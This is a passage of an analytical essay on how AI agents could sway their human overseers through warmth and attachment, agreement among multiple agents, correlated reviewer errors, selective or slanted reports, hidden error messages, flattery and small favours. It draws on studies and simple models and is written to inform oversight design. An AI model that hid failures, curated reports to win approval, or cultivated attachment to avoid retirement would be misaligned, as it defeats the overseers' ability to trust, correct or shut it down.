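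Using the warm AI for a month had no measurable effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. It improved their mood a little right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Conversations about personal problems left people with slightly worse emotional health than conversations about policy did.

Participants could easily tell when the AI remembered them, but memory didn't make it more likeable, engaging or helpful, though it did make people see the AI as slightly more of a friend (+2.98). Warm versions without memory seemed more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner may give an impression of shared history even when there isn't any. An agent's reference to the bug from March may therefore matter less than one would expect.

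The topic often mattered more than the style. Personal conversations increased reliance by 8.61 points compared with policy debates, about three times the effect of warmth. Engineers and their agents mostly discuss code, which is probably closer to a policy debate than to a personal conversation. This is another reason to expect weaker effects at work, unless an engineer also talks to the agent about her personal life.

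A single session had no clear effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, or on their beliefs about AI consciousness, but four weeks of use affected both. People who had used the warm AI were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious and can feel things, although most still thought they weren't. An overseer who came to believe this might hesitate to retire a system out of concern for it. That concern could be a serious moral reason, but the belief behind it would have come from the system's manner and not from new evidence about whether it is conscious.

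#### Where commercial models sit

Kirk and colleagues also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10, and average scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama steered at a strength of 0.28, which is more than half the strength at which attachment peaked.

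One possible cause is that developers train on ratings of short conversations, and a warm AI has its biggest advantage in the first session. Kirk and colleagues make this argument, and it fits the earlier account of approval training. The trend alone can't establish the cause, because developers may also have chosen to make their assistants friendlier. The test also covers nothing released since 2025.

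#### No oversight decision

Participants in the trial did not have to approve, restrict or retire anything. They never checked work with known faults, and their ratings had no consequences for the AI. A person can be sad to finish a month of conversations and still be willing to report that the AI gave bad advice.

The researchers did collect evidence on influence. Each week, participants talked with the AI about a moral dilemma, donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they would stay in the study. The results are reserved for a separate manuscript. They would show whether people who were more attached were also easier to persuade. Being persuaded in these discussions is still different from letting a faulty change through, but it is much closer to that than a rating of sadness is.

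### Grief after an update

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of how ordinary users reacted when companies changed AI systems they were attached to. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts, comparing the 30 days before and after each of two major updates. In February 2023, Replika, an AI companion app, abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users found it colder than the model they were used to.

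The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased, in addition to the complaints that any unpopular product change would produce. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts about this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

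Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that people's reactions to losing an AI companion depended on how final the loss seemed, how human they thought the companion was, and whom or what they held responsible. An engineer whose agent gets a new version number on Monday may not feel any loss, especially if the agent keeps its name and writing style.

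De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on a forum devoted to a chatbot are likely to be unusually keen on it. The posts contain no clinical diagnoses, and it's hard to know how much of the reaction came from the apps' design and how much from their users' circumstances. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and isn't bad in itself, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

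Users' attachment may also weaken oversight, because a company may hesitate to change a system that people will grieve for. Users' protests over the retirement of GPT-4o show that this pressure can be public and organised. The ChatGPT figures are more relevant here because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that many people also use at work. But there is no comparable count of grief among professional reviewers.

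### Attachment to one system and membership of a group

The trial and the Reddit study are about a bond between one person and one AI, while Kunda and Barker studied people who belonged to a group. Attachment to an individual and attachment to a group often go together, but a person can have either without the other. For example, she can love her colleagues and despise the company.

Psychologists have long distinguished between groups that people join for the other members and groups they join for what the group stands for. Someone in the first kind has little reason to stay once her friends leave, while someone in the second can remain loyal as members come and go. Grugulis and colleagues describe a version of this from Richard Edwards, who argued that employees in very small firms were loyal to the owner personally because they saw him every day. As firms grew and that contact disappeared,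 the loyalty faded and didn't transfer to "the organisation". ConsultancyCo used parties to try to preserve that loyalty after the company had grown too large for such personal contact with its founder.

The owner of a firm can't have a friendly word with 10,000 employees every morning, but an AI agent can. Edwards's account suggests that such daily contact could sustain personal loyalty in an organisation of any size, provided people can feel loyal to software.

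*Can Computers be Teammates?* (1996), by Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon, reports a small experiment that offers some evidence about the group side. In it, 56 people worked with a computer on a survival problem. Those who learned that their success depended partly on the computer's came to regard it as a teammate, rated its information more highly and changed their answers more to match it. Sharing a team label with the computer, without the shared stakes, had no such effect. The computer was primitive and the session short, but people were judging the computer's suggestions, which is closer to an oversight decision than anything in the month-long trial.

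If the finding holds for modern agents, a shared stake in the outcome may matter more than an agent's use of the word "we". An engineer whose bonus depends on a release has a stake in the agent's success even if the agent never writes "we" or a friendly note. A reviewer from another team who gains nothing from the release wouldn't have the same reason to see the agent as being on her side. Similarly, auditors can come to identify with the clients they are meant to check.

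Attachment and shared identity also predict different mistakes. Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with a rival's. An engineer who was attached to the old agent might argue for keeping it, then review the new one's work as strictly as before, or more strictly out of resentment. An engineer who identifies with a team that includes its agents might accept the switch without complaint and review the new agent's work leniently from its first day. A survey that measured only whether engineers would miss the old agent would not identify the second engineer.

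## Social proof and selected information

An engineer can approve a coding agent's bad work even if she feels no attachment to the agent and doesn't see it as part of her team. Recommendations from other agents (social proof) and a selective summary (information curation) could each make her more likely to approve the work without changing how she feels about the agent.

### Two reasons to follow a group

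Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people take a group's agreement as evidence about what is true, from normative influence, in which they agree to be accepted or avoid being left out. An engineer who approves a change because she thinks "two reviewers ran this and it worked" is responding to informational influence. The influence is normative if she doubts the change but approves it because she doesn't want to be the only person holding up a release.

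People sometimes follow a group even when it is plainly wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people did an easy visual task after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group in 37% of the trials.

The right remedy depends on why an engineer follows other reviewers. If she follows them for information, she needs to know what they checked and whether they checked it separately. That wouldn't help much if she were trying to fit in, but letting her record a verdict before she sees theirs might.

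### Songs and upvotes

Some of the best evidence on social proof comes from websites, where researchers can change what people see of each other's choices. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music market where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Only some participants could see what earlier participants had chosen. The researchers ran several copies of the market side by side, each with the same songs. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made hits harder to predict. A song's quality only partly determined its success, although the best songs rarely did poorly.

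In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later showed 12,207 participants the songs' popularity in reverse, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole didn't settle into the false order.

A single vote can influence later ratings. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site whose users rate each other's comments. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. An undeserved positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Undeserved negative ratings had no comparable effect, because other users corrected them. The positive effect came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting, and it varied by topic.

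If code reviewers behave the same way, an unearned approval will last longer than an unearned objection, since an objection gives people a reason to check. That would benefit an agent whose work gets its first approval from another agent. But code reviewers may behave differently, because downloading a mediocre song does little harm and there is no correct answer to whether a comment is good, whereas an engineer can run the code and may have to fix it if it fails.

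### Several agents with one opinion

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, asked whether a group of AI agents could pressure people as a human group does. Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents agreed with the person on one topic and disagreed on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments, so the conditions differed only in how many agents presented them.

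People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents moved people no further than three did. When the two topics were analysed separately, only one showed an effect.

More participants reported pressure to agree as the number of agents grew, from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One person compared the five agents to a high school clique. But participants didn't report more informational influence from larger groups, and they found the arguments about as convincing whoever presented them. Song and colleagues conclude that the agents produced normative but not informational influence, perhaps because people assume that AI agents all run on the same underlying system. They suspect that five agents applied enough pressure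 to provoke resistance. They may be right, but the people in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average, and with around 30 people per group, the study could have missed a real effect.

Unfortunately for code review, people don't seem to discount agreement between AI systems when a question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and then gave a final answer. Every model was right 70% of the time. The table shows the results for three models.

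| Prediction | Switched to the models' majority answer: all agreed / one dissented | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: all agreed / one dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

Following a unanimous panel was reasonable, because such panels tended to be accurate and often moved people to the right answer. In two of the three tasks, panels of three models gave better results than a single model, raising average accuracy on income from 70.6% to 73.7%. Panels of five gave no clear improvement over a single model. But when a unanimous panel was wrong about someone's income, about four in five people who had started with the right answer abandoned it. One dissenting model prevented many of these mistakes.

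Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels names, faces and a conversational tone, but this did not significantly change how far people followed them. The result fits Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that a friendly tone did little by itself.

The order in which agents come to agree may matter too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss factual claims and questions of value with three agents. On factual claims, people changed their minds fastest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and least when two agents supported them and one objected. In a third version, the two supporters joined the objector one after the other, and people ended up more confident than those who faced a lone objector throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody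 has added any. Some participants instead became suspicious of agents that switched sides without explanation.

An engineer who watches three agents discuss a change might see two of them drop their objections and assume that someone has answered those objections, when the agents may only have copied each other.

### What five approvals are worth

How much the engineer should trust agreeing reviewers depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose she starts with even odds that a change is sound, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. A reviewer then approves 80% of sound changes and 20% of faulty ones, so one approval multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Five independent approvals do this five times:

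odds that the change is sound = 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

Suppose an overseer thinks a piece of work is as likely to be flawed as sound, and each AI reviewer is four times as likely to approve sound work as flawed work. If five reviewers err independently and all approve, she can be 99.9% confident that the work is sound. If they are copies that share every error, the last four approvals add nothing, so the odds are 4 to 1 and she should be only 80% confident. She can't tell these cases apart from the five approvals on her screen.

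Most groups of reviewers fall between these extremes. In a simple model, all five reviewers share a single verdict on some fraction of the changes and judge the rest independently. That fraction equals the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Correlation between errors | Confidence justified by five approvals |
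|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% |
| 0.21 | 91.0% |
| 0.56 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 80% |

A small overlap between reviewers causes most of the increase in risk. At a correlation of 0.1, the chance that an approved change is faulty is already about 5%, roughly 50 times what it would be with independent reviewers.

The values 0.21 and 0.56 come from real AI judges, the models that developers use to decide which of two answers is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

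effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The main group had ten judges built from five small open models. Their average correlation was 0.21, so together they provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. This doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

Stronger models also made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, since a mislabelled question makes every judge who answers it correctly look wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding false labels barely changed the result for their ten small models. But those models made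 many more real errors, so the test is less reassuring about the stronger ones.

Using models from several companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer, and also if they were more accurate. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, having different developers made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. But a group that mixed the two kinds got 91.5% of its majority votes right, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A company that added weak reviewers just to get independent ones could end up with worse reviews.

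Agreement alone can't show how much error the reviewers share. Methods that estimate accuracy without known answers typically assume independent errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when models share errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

### Uncertainty absorption

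A summary, like an approval, can stand in for evidence. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on a conclusion drawn from evidence without the evidence itself. A technician who has seen a part fail two tests out of ten might tell a manager that it is basically reliable, and the manager might tell a director that it is ready. The director never hears about the failures and can't easily check the conclusion, so has to trust whoever drew it. March and Simon argued that the people who draw these conclusions gain considerable influence over decisions that are formally someone else's.

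A coding agent absorbs uncertainty when it runs 300 tests and writes that the main ones pass. Companies that use several agents may add more layers, with one agent doing the work, another collecting the results and a third writing to the engineer. If each agent leaves out just 20% of the warnings it has, only about half of the original warnings reach the engineer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

People in this position can also shape decisions deliberately. In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), Andrew Pettigrew followed a company's purchase of a computer. A manager controlled what information reached the board and filtered it to favour the machine he preferred. Pettigrew argued that such gatekeepers have more room to do this when a decision is unfamiliar, because there is more uncertainty to exploit. Managers deciding whether to release or retire an AI system are often in a similar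 position to that board. Pettigrew studied a single case, though, and the manager knew which computer he wanted. An agent trained on approval might come to filter its reports without preferring any particular decision.

### How selective reports can double approvals

Slanted reports can influence an overseer even when she knows they are slanted. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a judge who believes there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor gathers and presents evidence and draws the correct conclusion from it, yet the prosecutor can get far more convictions than there are guilty defendants.

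The same arithmetic applies to an agent's reports. Suppose 30% of its outputs are sound, and the overseer approves anything that she thinks has at least a 50% chance of being sound. With no report, she would reject everything. With honest reports, she would approve the sound 30%. Now suppose a reporter calls all of the sound work "sound", along with three sevenths of the faulty work:

share called sound = 30% + (3/7 × 70%) = 60%

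Half of that 60% really is sound, so the report just meets her standard and she approves all of it. Approvals have doubled, and half of them are for faulty work. The curation effect, as defined earlier, is a gain of 30 percentage points over the full record.

These reports do not make the overseer's decisions more accurate. She is right about 70% of outputs: the 30% that are sound and approved, and the 40% that she rejects. She would also have been right 70% of the time if she had ignored the reporter and rejected everything.

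A stricter standard leaves the reporter less room:

| Confidence she requires | Faulty work the reporter can call sound | Share of all work approved | Faulty share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

#### The commitment assumption

The result depends on the strong assumption that the reporter commits to its rule before it sees the work, and that the overseer knows the rule and believes the reporter will follow it. Without that commitment, a reporter facing a faulty output would always prefer to call it sound. The overseer would expect this, learn nothing from the word "sound", and go back to rejecting everything.

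*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers reporters that follow their announced rule only some of the time. In its example, a political leader can sometimes dictate a central bank's report, and the firm that reads the report can't tell when this has happened. In the overseer's case, suppose the reporter calls all work sound whenever it breaks its rule. Even if the rule is perfectly honest, the reporter then has to follow it at least 57% of the time. Otherwise it calls more than three sevenths of the faulty work sound, and the overseer should stop believing those reports.

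An AI agent has something like commitment, since its reporting habits stay much the same until the developer changes the model. But nobody tells the engineer what those habits are, so she has to learn them from experience, as she does with an agent's exaggeration. If she thinks the agent is more honest than it is, the agent can do even better than the prosecutor. If she believed every report, she could approve all of the agent's work even though 70% of it was faulty.

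A reporter sometimes needs no commitment, because it can show real evidence and leave the rest out. Suppose 60% of an agent's changes pass the standard tests, including all the sound ones, and half of those that pass are faulty. The agent can get the same 60% approved without making a false statement by reporting each pass and not mentioning any other checks it ran.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis also suggests a partial remedy, which is to have the overseer score each output by how likely she thinks it is to be sound. The prosecutor gains because the judge has to make a yes-or-no decision. With scores, the selective reporter would get 0.5 for 60% of its outputs and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.3. An honest reporter would get the same average, with 1 for 30% of its outputs and 0 for the rest. Training on her scores would therefore not reward selective reporting over honest reporting,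 provided she knew the selective reporter's rule. She would still have to decide which outputs to approve.

### Feedback from people who see part of the work

Raters usually don't know a model's reporting habits. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models what training rewards in that situation. In the model, an AI system knows everything that happened, but the rater sees only part of the record and fills in the rest from her own beliefs. Training on her ratings produces a system that maximises how good its work looks to her, which can differ from how good it is.

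One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no message can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried. To illustrate the incentive with invented scores, suppose she gives 10 for a success, 5 for an untouched system, 2 for an openly reported failure and 0 for a failure she knows the agent hid. If installation works half the time, an agent that reports its errors averages (10 + 2) / 2 = 6.

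If the overseer thinks that one in five silent records conceals a failure, she rates a silent record 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. An agent that hides its errors therefore averages (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, although she would give it only 5 if she knew about them. Training then favours the worse agent. To remove the incentive to hide errors, she would have to believe that more than 60% of silent records conceal failures.

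Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system makes a person overestimate its performance. The booking assistant did much the same to simulated users when it learned to conceal failed bookings.

The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a system gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and an overly suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the systems that look best to the rater aren't actually the best, they must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same visible record.

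They also tried adjusting the training for what the rater couldn't see. In small simulations with an artificial rater, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the ratings weren't enough to show that the rater disliked hidden errors. The adjustment also requires the developer to know what each rater believes about the parts they can't see, which would be very hard with real people.

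### What AI summaries change

Summaries can also slant a decision by accident. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined language models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the classification changed in about 22% of cases. About 6% of the summaries leaned clearly towards the beginning of the text, which matters if a report puts successes first and failures later.

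Only some of the changes favoured the original writer. When the models summarised product reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral. For news interviews, it was from negative to neutral, but many neutral interviews also became negative. An engineer might worry more about a summary that makes a negative test report sound neutral than about one that tones down a positive report. But the models were summarising other people's writing, so the study can't show how an agent summarises its own work. All of the models were also small or old by current standards.

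Alessa and colleagues also tested ways to correct the problem. One of the more effective methods divides the source into three parts and gives each about the same space in the summary. That should help a summary include a failure near the end of a log, but equal space isn't always right, because one serious failure can matter more than everything else in the log.

A change of framing matters only if it affects what readers do. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether framing affected the choices of 336 people who were deciding how to alter US defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one that framed the question around particular values. Even with the content controlled, people made different budget choices when the chatbot used a value-based frame. Some whose values clashed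 with the frame held their original preference more firmly. The conversations were about politics, where values matter more than in a test report.

A developer could also search for effective wording automatically. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing to theories of persuasion like Kamenica and Gentzkow's and uses language models to search for effective framings. Its example is a clothing brand that chooses which discounts to offer and which slogan to put on them. An agent likewise chooses which test results to report and whether to call a failure "a known limitation".

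More information may weaken the effect of wording, at least in people. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a choice between a safe option and a gamble, with the safe option worded as either lives saved or lives lost. Students could open cards with further information before deciding. When they opened at most one card, their choices differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. However, the students decided how many cards to open, so the more careful ones may have opened more. The cards helped language models less, and two of the six still showed gaps of 28 to 66 points. A second AI reviewer that reads the agent's summary may therefore also be swayed by how the summary is worded.

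### The case for summaries

One objection is that overseers need summaries. A manager who tried to read millions of lines of logs before a release would probably miss the important parts. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending a whole hour with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about the work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

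Fair summaries can greatly improve an overseer's decisions. Suppose she has ten outputs to judge, 30% of such outputs are sound, and she has time to examine only one in full. Without summaries, she should reject the other nine, and she would judge about 7.3 of the ten correctly on average. If summaries lead her to the right verdict 90% of the time, she would judge about nine correctly. With the selective reports in the persuasion example, she would judge about 7.3 correctly, no better than with no reports.

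Her results therefore depend on what the writer of the summary stands to gain. An agent has a reason to slant its summary if training rewards it for approval, while a separate summariser paid for by the overseer's employer has less reason to. But the separate summariser might miss the same things as the agent, especially if it is a copy of the same model. The agent also has information that an outsider would struggle to find, such as which parts of the change it was least sure about. An engineer might do best with the agent's own summary and the full list of failed tests, which is usually short enough to read.

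## How human supervisors are won over by those they supervise

An engineer who has the full list of failed tests might still let a small fault pass to avoid spoiling a pleasant working relationship. The argument's third premise is that influence affects decisions like this one. Most of the evidence on this premise comes from managers, buyers, auditors and regulators, many of whom have daily contact with the people they judge or depend on them for information.

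### Flattering the boss

Ingratiation means trying to make someone like you, usually through praise, agreement or favours. Randall Gordon combined 69 studies of it in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) and found that it makes people like the ingratiator more, but doesn't reliably bring rewards. A later meta-analysis, *Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes* (Higgins, Judge and Ferris, 2003), found that ingratiation at work was modestly linked to being liked and to getting one's way. Part of that link may exist because it's easier to compliment a boss who already thinks well of you.

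Praise works most reliably when it comes from an equal or a superior. Praise from a subordinate has more mixed results, so an engineer who thinks of her coding agent as a junior should be less swayed by its compliments. They may sway her more if the agent keeps finding bugs she couldn't have found, because a compliment on her design might then feel like one from a senior colleague.

Obvious flattery can also backfire. The psychologist Edward Jones described an "ingratiator's dilemma", in which the people who most need someone's favour are the ones whose compliments look most suspicious. Later research suggests that excessive ingratiation embarrasses supervisors and makes them avoid the employee. Colleagues who witness it tend to resent the flatterer, so flattery works better in private.

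AI systems fit this pattern only partly. The users who complained about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 reacted as one would expect from the research. But an agent cannot be promoted, so its praise may look less suspicious than a subordinate's, and Fogg and Nass found that even empty praise from a computer can win people over. An agent can also give everyone on a team the same compliment in separate conversations without anyone noticing.

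Flattery can do harm even when the flatterer gains little from it. For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed chief executives of American companies and the managers and directors around them. Chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgement. They were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and eventually more likely to lose their jobs. Overconfident executives may attract flatterers, so a survey can't prove that the flattery caused all of this.

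These executives were persisting with their own strategies, not approving a flatterer's work. The closest case in AI oversight is probably a manager who chose an agent and has to decide months later whether to keep it. If the agent has told her every week how well she set it up, she may find it harder to admit that she chose badly.

### Small gifts at someone else's expense

Compliments can seem informative, which makes it hard to tell why they work. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) avoided this problem by studying small gifts that carried no information.

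In their laboratory experiment, a decision maker bought one of two products on behalf of a client, who was another participant. The products were lotteries with two equally likely payoffs, such as 5 or 11, and the decision maker received the same wage whichever she chose. Before the producers learned what their lotteries would pay, one of them got a token that he could keep or give to the decision maker, who would then receive two tokens. The gift therefore couldn't signal a good product, and it couldn't earn future favours because everyone was anonymous and changed partners after each of the 20 rounds.

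The task was easy. When gifts were impossible, decision makers picked the product that the client preferred 92% of the time, and fewer than 10% chose a lottery that was clearly worse. When the producer of the worse lottery gave them a gift, almost 50% chose it. By the earlier formula, the influence of two tokens was about 40 percentage points. When the producer of the better lottery kept the token, the share who chose that lottery fell from over 90% to under 60%.

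Recipients understood why they had received the gift and repaid it anyway. They estimated quite accurately how often they had served the client, but believed gifts swayed other people more than themselves. Doctors seem to share this belief. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a 2001 survey by Steinman and colleagues in which 39% of medical residents thought drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84% thought they affected other doctors'. So it may not help much to ask reviewers whether an agent's friendliness influences them.

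The gift had a smaller effect when decision makers bought for themselves than when a client was paying, and the effect disappeared if the giver's product was much worse. A code reviewer is often in a similar position to someone buying for a client, since most of the faults she lets through will affect the software's users rather than her.

#### Remedies that failed

Disclosure, the usual remedy for gifts, didn't work here. Decision makers behaved much the same when they knew the client would learn about the gift and which product the decision maker had bought. Malmendier and Schmidt explain this by arguing that people repay a gift because it strengthens their bond with the giver and makes them care more about the giver, and disclosure doesn't weaken that bond.

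Limits on gift size would have made things worse, because decision makers favoured the giver 68% of the time after the small gift and only 50% after one three times as large. Malmendier and Schmidt's explanation is that people repay a favour to the extent that it exceeds their expectations, and decision makers had expected producers to pass on the larger gift. This pattern may not hold elsewhere. In a field experiment by Armin Falk, which they cite, a charity sent about 10,000 letters asking for donations. A small gift in the envelope raised the frequency of donations by 17%, and a large one by 75%.

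Giving decision makers a share of the client's profits reduced the gift's effect, but clients offered a share only 30% of the time. When clients could have offered one and didn't, almost 70% of decision makers bought a much worse product from the giver. A company that talks about rewarding careful review and then doesn't do it could end up worse off than one that never raised the idea.

#### What a coding agent could give

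An agent can do favours, though it can't hand over tokens. It might clear a tedious backlog without being asked, or credit the engineer in its weekly report with an improvement. Unexpected favours like these are closer to the experiment than a routine thank-you, which most reviewers will have come to expect.

Even when thanks have become routine, stopping them could affect reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers are used to warm notes, and a new version of the agent writes plain ones. If the reviewers react like the decision makers who didn't get a token, they will reject some sound work. Training on approval would then bring the warm notes back, even if they no longer raised approval above its original level.

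It's less clear that people feel indebted to software, though in another small experiment from 1997, Fogg and Nass found that people did more work for a computer that had helped them than for a different computer. The gift experiments involved students, 740 of them according to the American Economic Association's summary *You owe me* (2017). Professional reviewers have reputations and standards that a student playing a buyer for an hour doesn't have.

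Schmidt told the association that gifts should be abolished in some domains, and he asks students on his website not to give him any. Abolishing them would be easier with an AI agent than with a salesman, because a company can automatically remove thanks from the agent's notes before the reviewer reads them. Removing favours would be harder, since many of them are useful work.

### Auditors who know the client

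Clients influence some auditors despite their professional standards. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed practising auditors and found that those who identified more strongly with a client were more willing to accept the client's preferred position in a disagreement about its accounts. Auditors with more experience, or a stronger sense of belonging to their profession, were less willing to do so.

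Tim Bauer's experiments in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments* (2015) help show whether a sense of belonging comes before agreement, which a survey can't establish. Auditors who identified more strongly with a client agreed more with its view, but the difference shrank when Bauer first reminded them of their professional identity. If reviewers of AI systems respond in the same way, a company might get some benefit from a brief reminder at the start of each review that the reviewer works for the people who will use the software. The reminder could lose its effect after many reviews.

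Factory inspections provide evidence from real decisions. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had inspected the same factory before, when the factory was paying for the audit, and when the audit team had less experience or training.

A returning auditor might report fewer violations because the factory has fixed them, or because she already knows which apparent problems are harmless. But she might also have become lenient towards a manager she likes, or stopped looking where she found nothing last time. Reports of violations alone don't show which of these happened, so it is hard to apply the result to an engineer who reviews the same agent's work for a year.

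Payment matters separately from familiarity. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after an experiment changed how they were chosen, paid and checked. An AI agent doesn't pay its reviewer, so familiarity would be the greater concern, although the agent's developer might pay an outside evaluator.

### A price for silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modeled how a supervisor can end up protecting the person she supervises. In his model, a principal, such as a company's owner, wants an agent to do good work but can't observe the work. A supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent, which she can report to the principal or hide, but can't forge.

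If the evidence is bad for the agent, he benefits from keeping it hidden. He can offer the supervisor part of that benefit in return for her silence, which may leave them both better off at the principal's expense. He could offer money, but also help with her own work or continued friendship. To prevent this, the principal has to make an honest report worth more to the supervisor than anything the agent could offer her.

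A simple version with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Suppose that reporting a fault is worth 10 to a supervisor, perhaps in credit from her manager. If she stays silent, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, which would cost her 100. Silence also preserves a relationship that she would otherwise lose. She does better by staying silent if

value of the relationship > 10 + (0.05 × 100) = 15

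The company can raise this threshold by checking more often. At a 20% chance of being caught, the threshold becomes 10 + (0.2 × 100) = 30. Raising the reward for a report from 10 to 25 would have the same effect at the original 5%. According to Malmendier and Schmidt's summary, laboratory experiments on bribery by Klaus Abbink and colleagues support the general idea. A chance of penalties significantly reduced corruption, as did staff rotation, which stops a relationship from becoming valuable.

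In most workplaces, a single report doesn't end a relationship, so what matters is how much of it the supervisor expects to lose. Suppose the relationship is worth 60 to her.

| What she is considering | Chance that it ends the relationship | Expected loss | At a threshold of 15 | At a threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fault in an easygoing colleague's work | 10% | 6 | Reports | Reports |
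| Reporting a fault in a touchy colleague's work | 40% | 24 | Stays silent | Reports |
| Recommending dismissal or retirement | 100% | 60 | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Coding agents usually react like the easygoing colleague, or better. If the engineer reports a bug, the agent fixes it and may thank her, so she loses almost nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that attachment will make her lenient about everyday faults. Retiring the agent is different because it certainly ends the relationship. With these numbers, she would be better off being honest only if the chance of being caught reached 50%. The results of the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues were consistent with this.

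Few reviewers make calculations like these. The decision makers in Malmendier and Schmidt's study had no relationship to protect, yet they still favoured the giver. Stronger checks may therefore deter deliberate silence but do less about a sense of obligation. Tirole's model also assumes that the agent knows what he is offering and why. An AI agent might provide something the engineer would be sorry to lose without having made a bargain, and its developer may not have intended one either.

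### How a regulator comes to share an industry's view

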